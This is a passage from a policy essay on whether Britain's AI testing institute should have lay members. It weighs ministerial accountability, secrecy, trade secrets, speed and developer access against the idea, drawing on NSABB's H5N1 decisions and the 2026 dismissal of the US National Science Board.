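One answer is that Britain already brings the public's values into government through elections. Rishi Sunak told The New York Times that companies can't mark their own homework and that the job belongs to "democratic institutions". Burnham said in November that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A lay member has no such mandate, because she would owe her seat to whoever appointed her and would not represent anyone.

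The reply is convincing on the broad choice of which harms to focus on. Kyle's decision to put security ahead of bias was controversial, but he made it openly, MPs could question him about it, and voters could hold it against his party. It's hard to see why two or three appointed laypeople should have been able to overrule him.

The case for leaving decisions to ministers is much weaker when the decision is whether to publish test results, because ministers aren't neutral about them. The government buys AI systems, wants AI companies to invest in Britain and wants good relations with Washington. An unwelcome finding could damage any of these. MPs also can't question a minister about a result they have never heard of. In the US, where the centre's staff reportedly answer informally to the White House, Congress has had to ask why the centre's assessments stopped appearing.

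In 2023 the UK government justified the institute partly by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations". Accountability through ministers works only when people outside the government can learn what the evaluations found. An outsider with the right to see withheld results, and to report that a minister had blocked one, would therefore provide accountability that elections don't. But a retired judge or a professor could fill that role as well as a bus driver could.

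### Secret material

Some of the institute's work deals with biological weapons, and its staff cooperate with the intelligence agencies, so a board member without security clearance couldn't see everything.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) faces the same problem. It advises on research that could help both medicine and bioweapons. The health secretary created it in 2004 after a panel of scientists recommended a similar body, according to *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a report for Congress. The board reviews a sensitive paper when the health secretary asks it to, according to NIH's *NSABB FAQ*, but it doesn't approve experiments.

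The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has outside members, but nobody on its roster looks like a lay member. NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists five people, who come from universities, hospitals and a biotechnology company. The board's 2024 charter, on the same page, allows up to 25 voting members and gives "Public Perspective" as the last of 21 optional fields they might come from, but it also requires every voting member to serve as a subject matter expert. The Act behind the board asks for expertise in ethics, among other subjects, but reserves no seat for the public (FindLaw, *42 U.S.C. § 283r*).

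The charter doesn't mention security clearance. It allows the health secretary to close a meeting, and officials can brief members on secret material when a case calls for it. Members therefore seem to need clearance for particular briefings, not to hold a seat. The National Academies, which also rely on outside volunteers to advise the US government, verify visitors' clearance each time they enter a secure building. By default, the Academies don't let anyone take notes in a classified session, even unclassified notes.

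In its best-known case, in late 2011, the board recommended that two papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals be published without key details. *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*, in The Scientist, quoted its members as writing that the potential harm "exceeded the benefits of publication". They wanted only vetted experts to see the full methods. *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, in Scientific American, reported that officials decided this was too difficult to arrange, which left the members to choose between full publication and none.

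In March 2012 the members read revised versions of the papers, and officials arranged a classified briefing for them (NSABB, 2012). They voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other (CIDRAP News, *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, 2012). Three weeks later the health secretary and the head of NIH agreed (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*).

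Eighteen experts had the same papers and still split two to one. Some of the disagreement was probably scientific, but some must have been about how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of open research, and a thoughtful layperson could have had a view on that.

The case also shows how a layperson could struggle. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, had worked on biosecurity for the health department for 20 years, and he called the briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had attended. A lay member hearing her first classified briefing would be much less likely to notice what was missing. Despite his experience, Osterholm didn't keep his seat. By 2014 the board hadn't met for over two years, and officials had let eleven of the original members go, including him, according to The Scientist's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity*, though their terms may simply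 have run out.

The nearest thing to a public seat in this field is a stakeholder seat on another US advisory group, the National Biodefense Science Board. One of its 13 voting members must come from an organisation that represents health care consumers, according to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* (2026), a call for members from October.

Secrecy is therefore a real obstacle, but I doubt it should decide the matter.

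Choosing between testing for bias and testing for bioweapons doesn't require access to instructions for making a bioweapon. For decisions that do involve secrets, the government could vet lay members as it vets its own staff, but it could then use vetting to keep out people it finds inconvenient.

### Trade secrets, speed and access

Developers' trade secrets are a smaller problem. The institute's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the column in Mint, and a lay member could sign one too. She would also have less use for the information than an expert. An academic who learns about an unreleased model may later advise one of the developer's competitors, while a retired midwife with no AI shares probably won't.

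A stronger objection is that a board would be too slow. The institute published its findings on Mythos within six days, while the NSABB took about four months to get from its first advice on the bird flu papers to a final decision. A board that voted on every result would make the institute too slow to be useful. But a board can agree on a rule in advance, for example that the institute must publish within 30 days unless the director records a reason, and then review those reasons every three months.

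The objection about access is the most serious. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill. If a developer thinks lay members will push to publish damaging results, it can stop sharing its models, and the institute will be unable to test them.

Still, the White House's request of September 2026, which interrupted access for 17 days, had nothing to do with how the institute is governed. Companies also benefit when people believe the results. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that month that the institute "would be a good candidate" for one of several outside evaluators. The columnist thought the institute's lack of commercial conflicts was one of its main attractions. A company that wants this credibility has some reason to put up with a few outsiders on a board.

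A law that compelled access would remove most of the problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, from May 2024, called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. Until Britain has such a law, it would be sensible to introduce lay members gradually and tell the companies exactly what those members will see.

### Independence without lay members

People who want lay members at an AI institute often also want it to be independent of ministers, but these are separate aims. A board made up entirely of experts can protect an institute from ministers, and a unit that has no board and takes orders from a minister can still have lay advisers.

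Congress created the US National Science Board in 1950 to guide the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, and to approve its major awards. The board's members are experts, mostly from universities and industry. They serve staggered six-year terms, which makes it harder for one president to replace them all, but in April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 by email, according to AP's *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026).

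The White House said a 2021 Supreme Court case raised doubts about whether people without Senate confirmation could use the National Science Board's powers. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, replied that dismissing the members would not solve that problem, according to NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026).

Although the board had its basis in an Act, its members were dismissed by email, and lay members would have been too. To be protected from dismissal, board members need a limit on the grounds for removal, like the one Parliament wrote for the embryology authority, and a government that respects it.

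If the concern is that ministers might suppress a bad result, the best protection is someone with a secure term and a legal right to publish, and an expert would do that job at least as well as a layperson. If the concern is instead that staff have too narrow an idea of which harms matter, lay members could help even if they only gave advice.

### Three places for a lay seat

| Where the lay members sit | What it would take in the UK | What they could decide | Main weakness |
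|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's own board | An Act, if the seats are to last | Priorities and rules on publication, by vote | Parliament would have to create a separate body first |
| An advisory committee | A minister's decision | Nothing, but they could question staff and publish advice | A minister can ignore it or let it lapse |
| A separate regulator | An Act | Whether to delay a release, restrict a model or fine a company | No direct say over what the institute tests |

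Lay members would have the most to decide at a regulator. If a model helps doctors diagnose rare diseases but also makes it slightly easier for a novice to write malware, the regulator has to decide whether it can go on sale, and no test score can settle that. The right decision may also depend on where the model is used, which is one reason the Ada Lovelace Institute wants testers to work with the regulators of particular sectors.

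But a regulator can act only on the evidence it has, so if the institute never looks for bias, the regulator's lay members will vote on models without knowing how biased those models are. Parliament could give the regulator the power and the budget to commission tests from the institute. Lay members would then have some influence over which harms the institute tests for, without sitting at the institute.

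Lay seats on the institute's own board make sense if it becomes a separate body for other reasons. Creating a corporation just to have them would be hard to justify, because a lay vote would matter in only a few decisions a year. That could change if the institute's job grows. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help set the requirements for British companies that test AI in critical infrastructure. Its choices would then affect who wins contracts, and members with no financial interest would be more valuable.

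An advisory committee is the only one of the three that a minister could set up now. In June 2026 the government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which works on skills and a voluntary code of ethics. Its members come from the AI assurance field, however, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. A lay committee for the institute would need terms that the consortium doesn't offer. Its members should be able to see a list of the results the institute has withheld, publish their own advice and get a written answer to it. With those rights they could do most of what a lay minority on a board could do, since a minority can't win a vote alone.

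The committee would last only as long as ministers wanted it. The taskforce's External Advisory Board seems to have stopped operating without an announcement. The US government has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since Trump returned to office (Riddle, 2026, *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say*).
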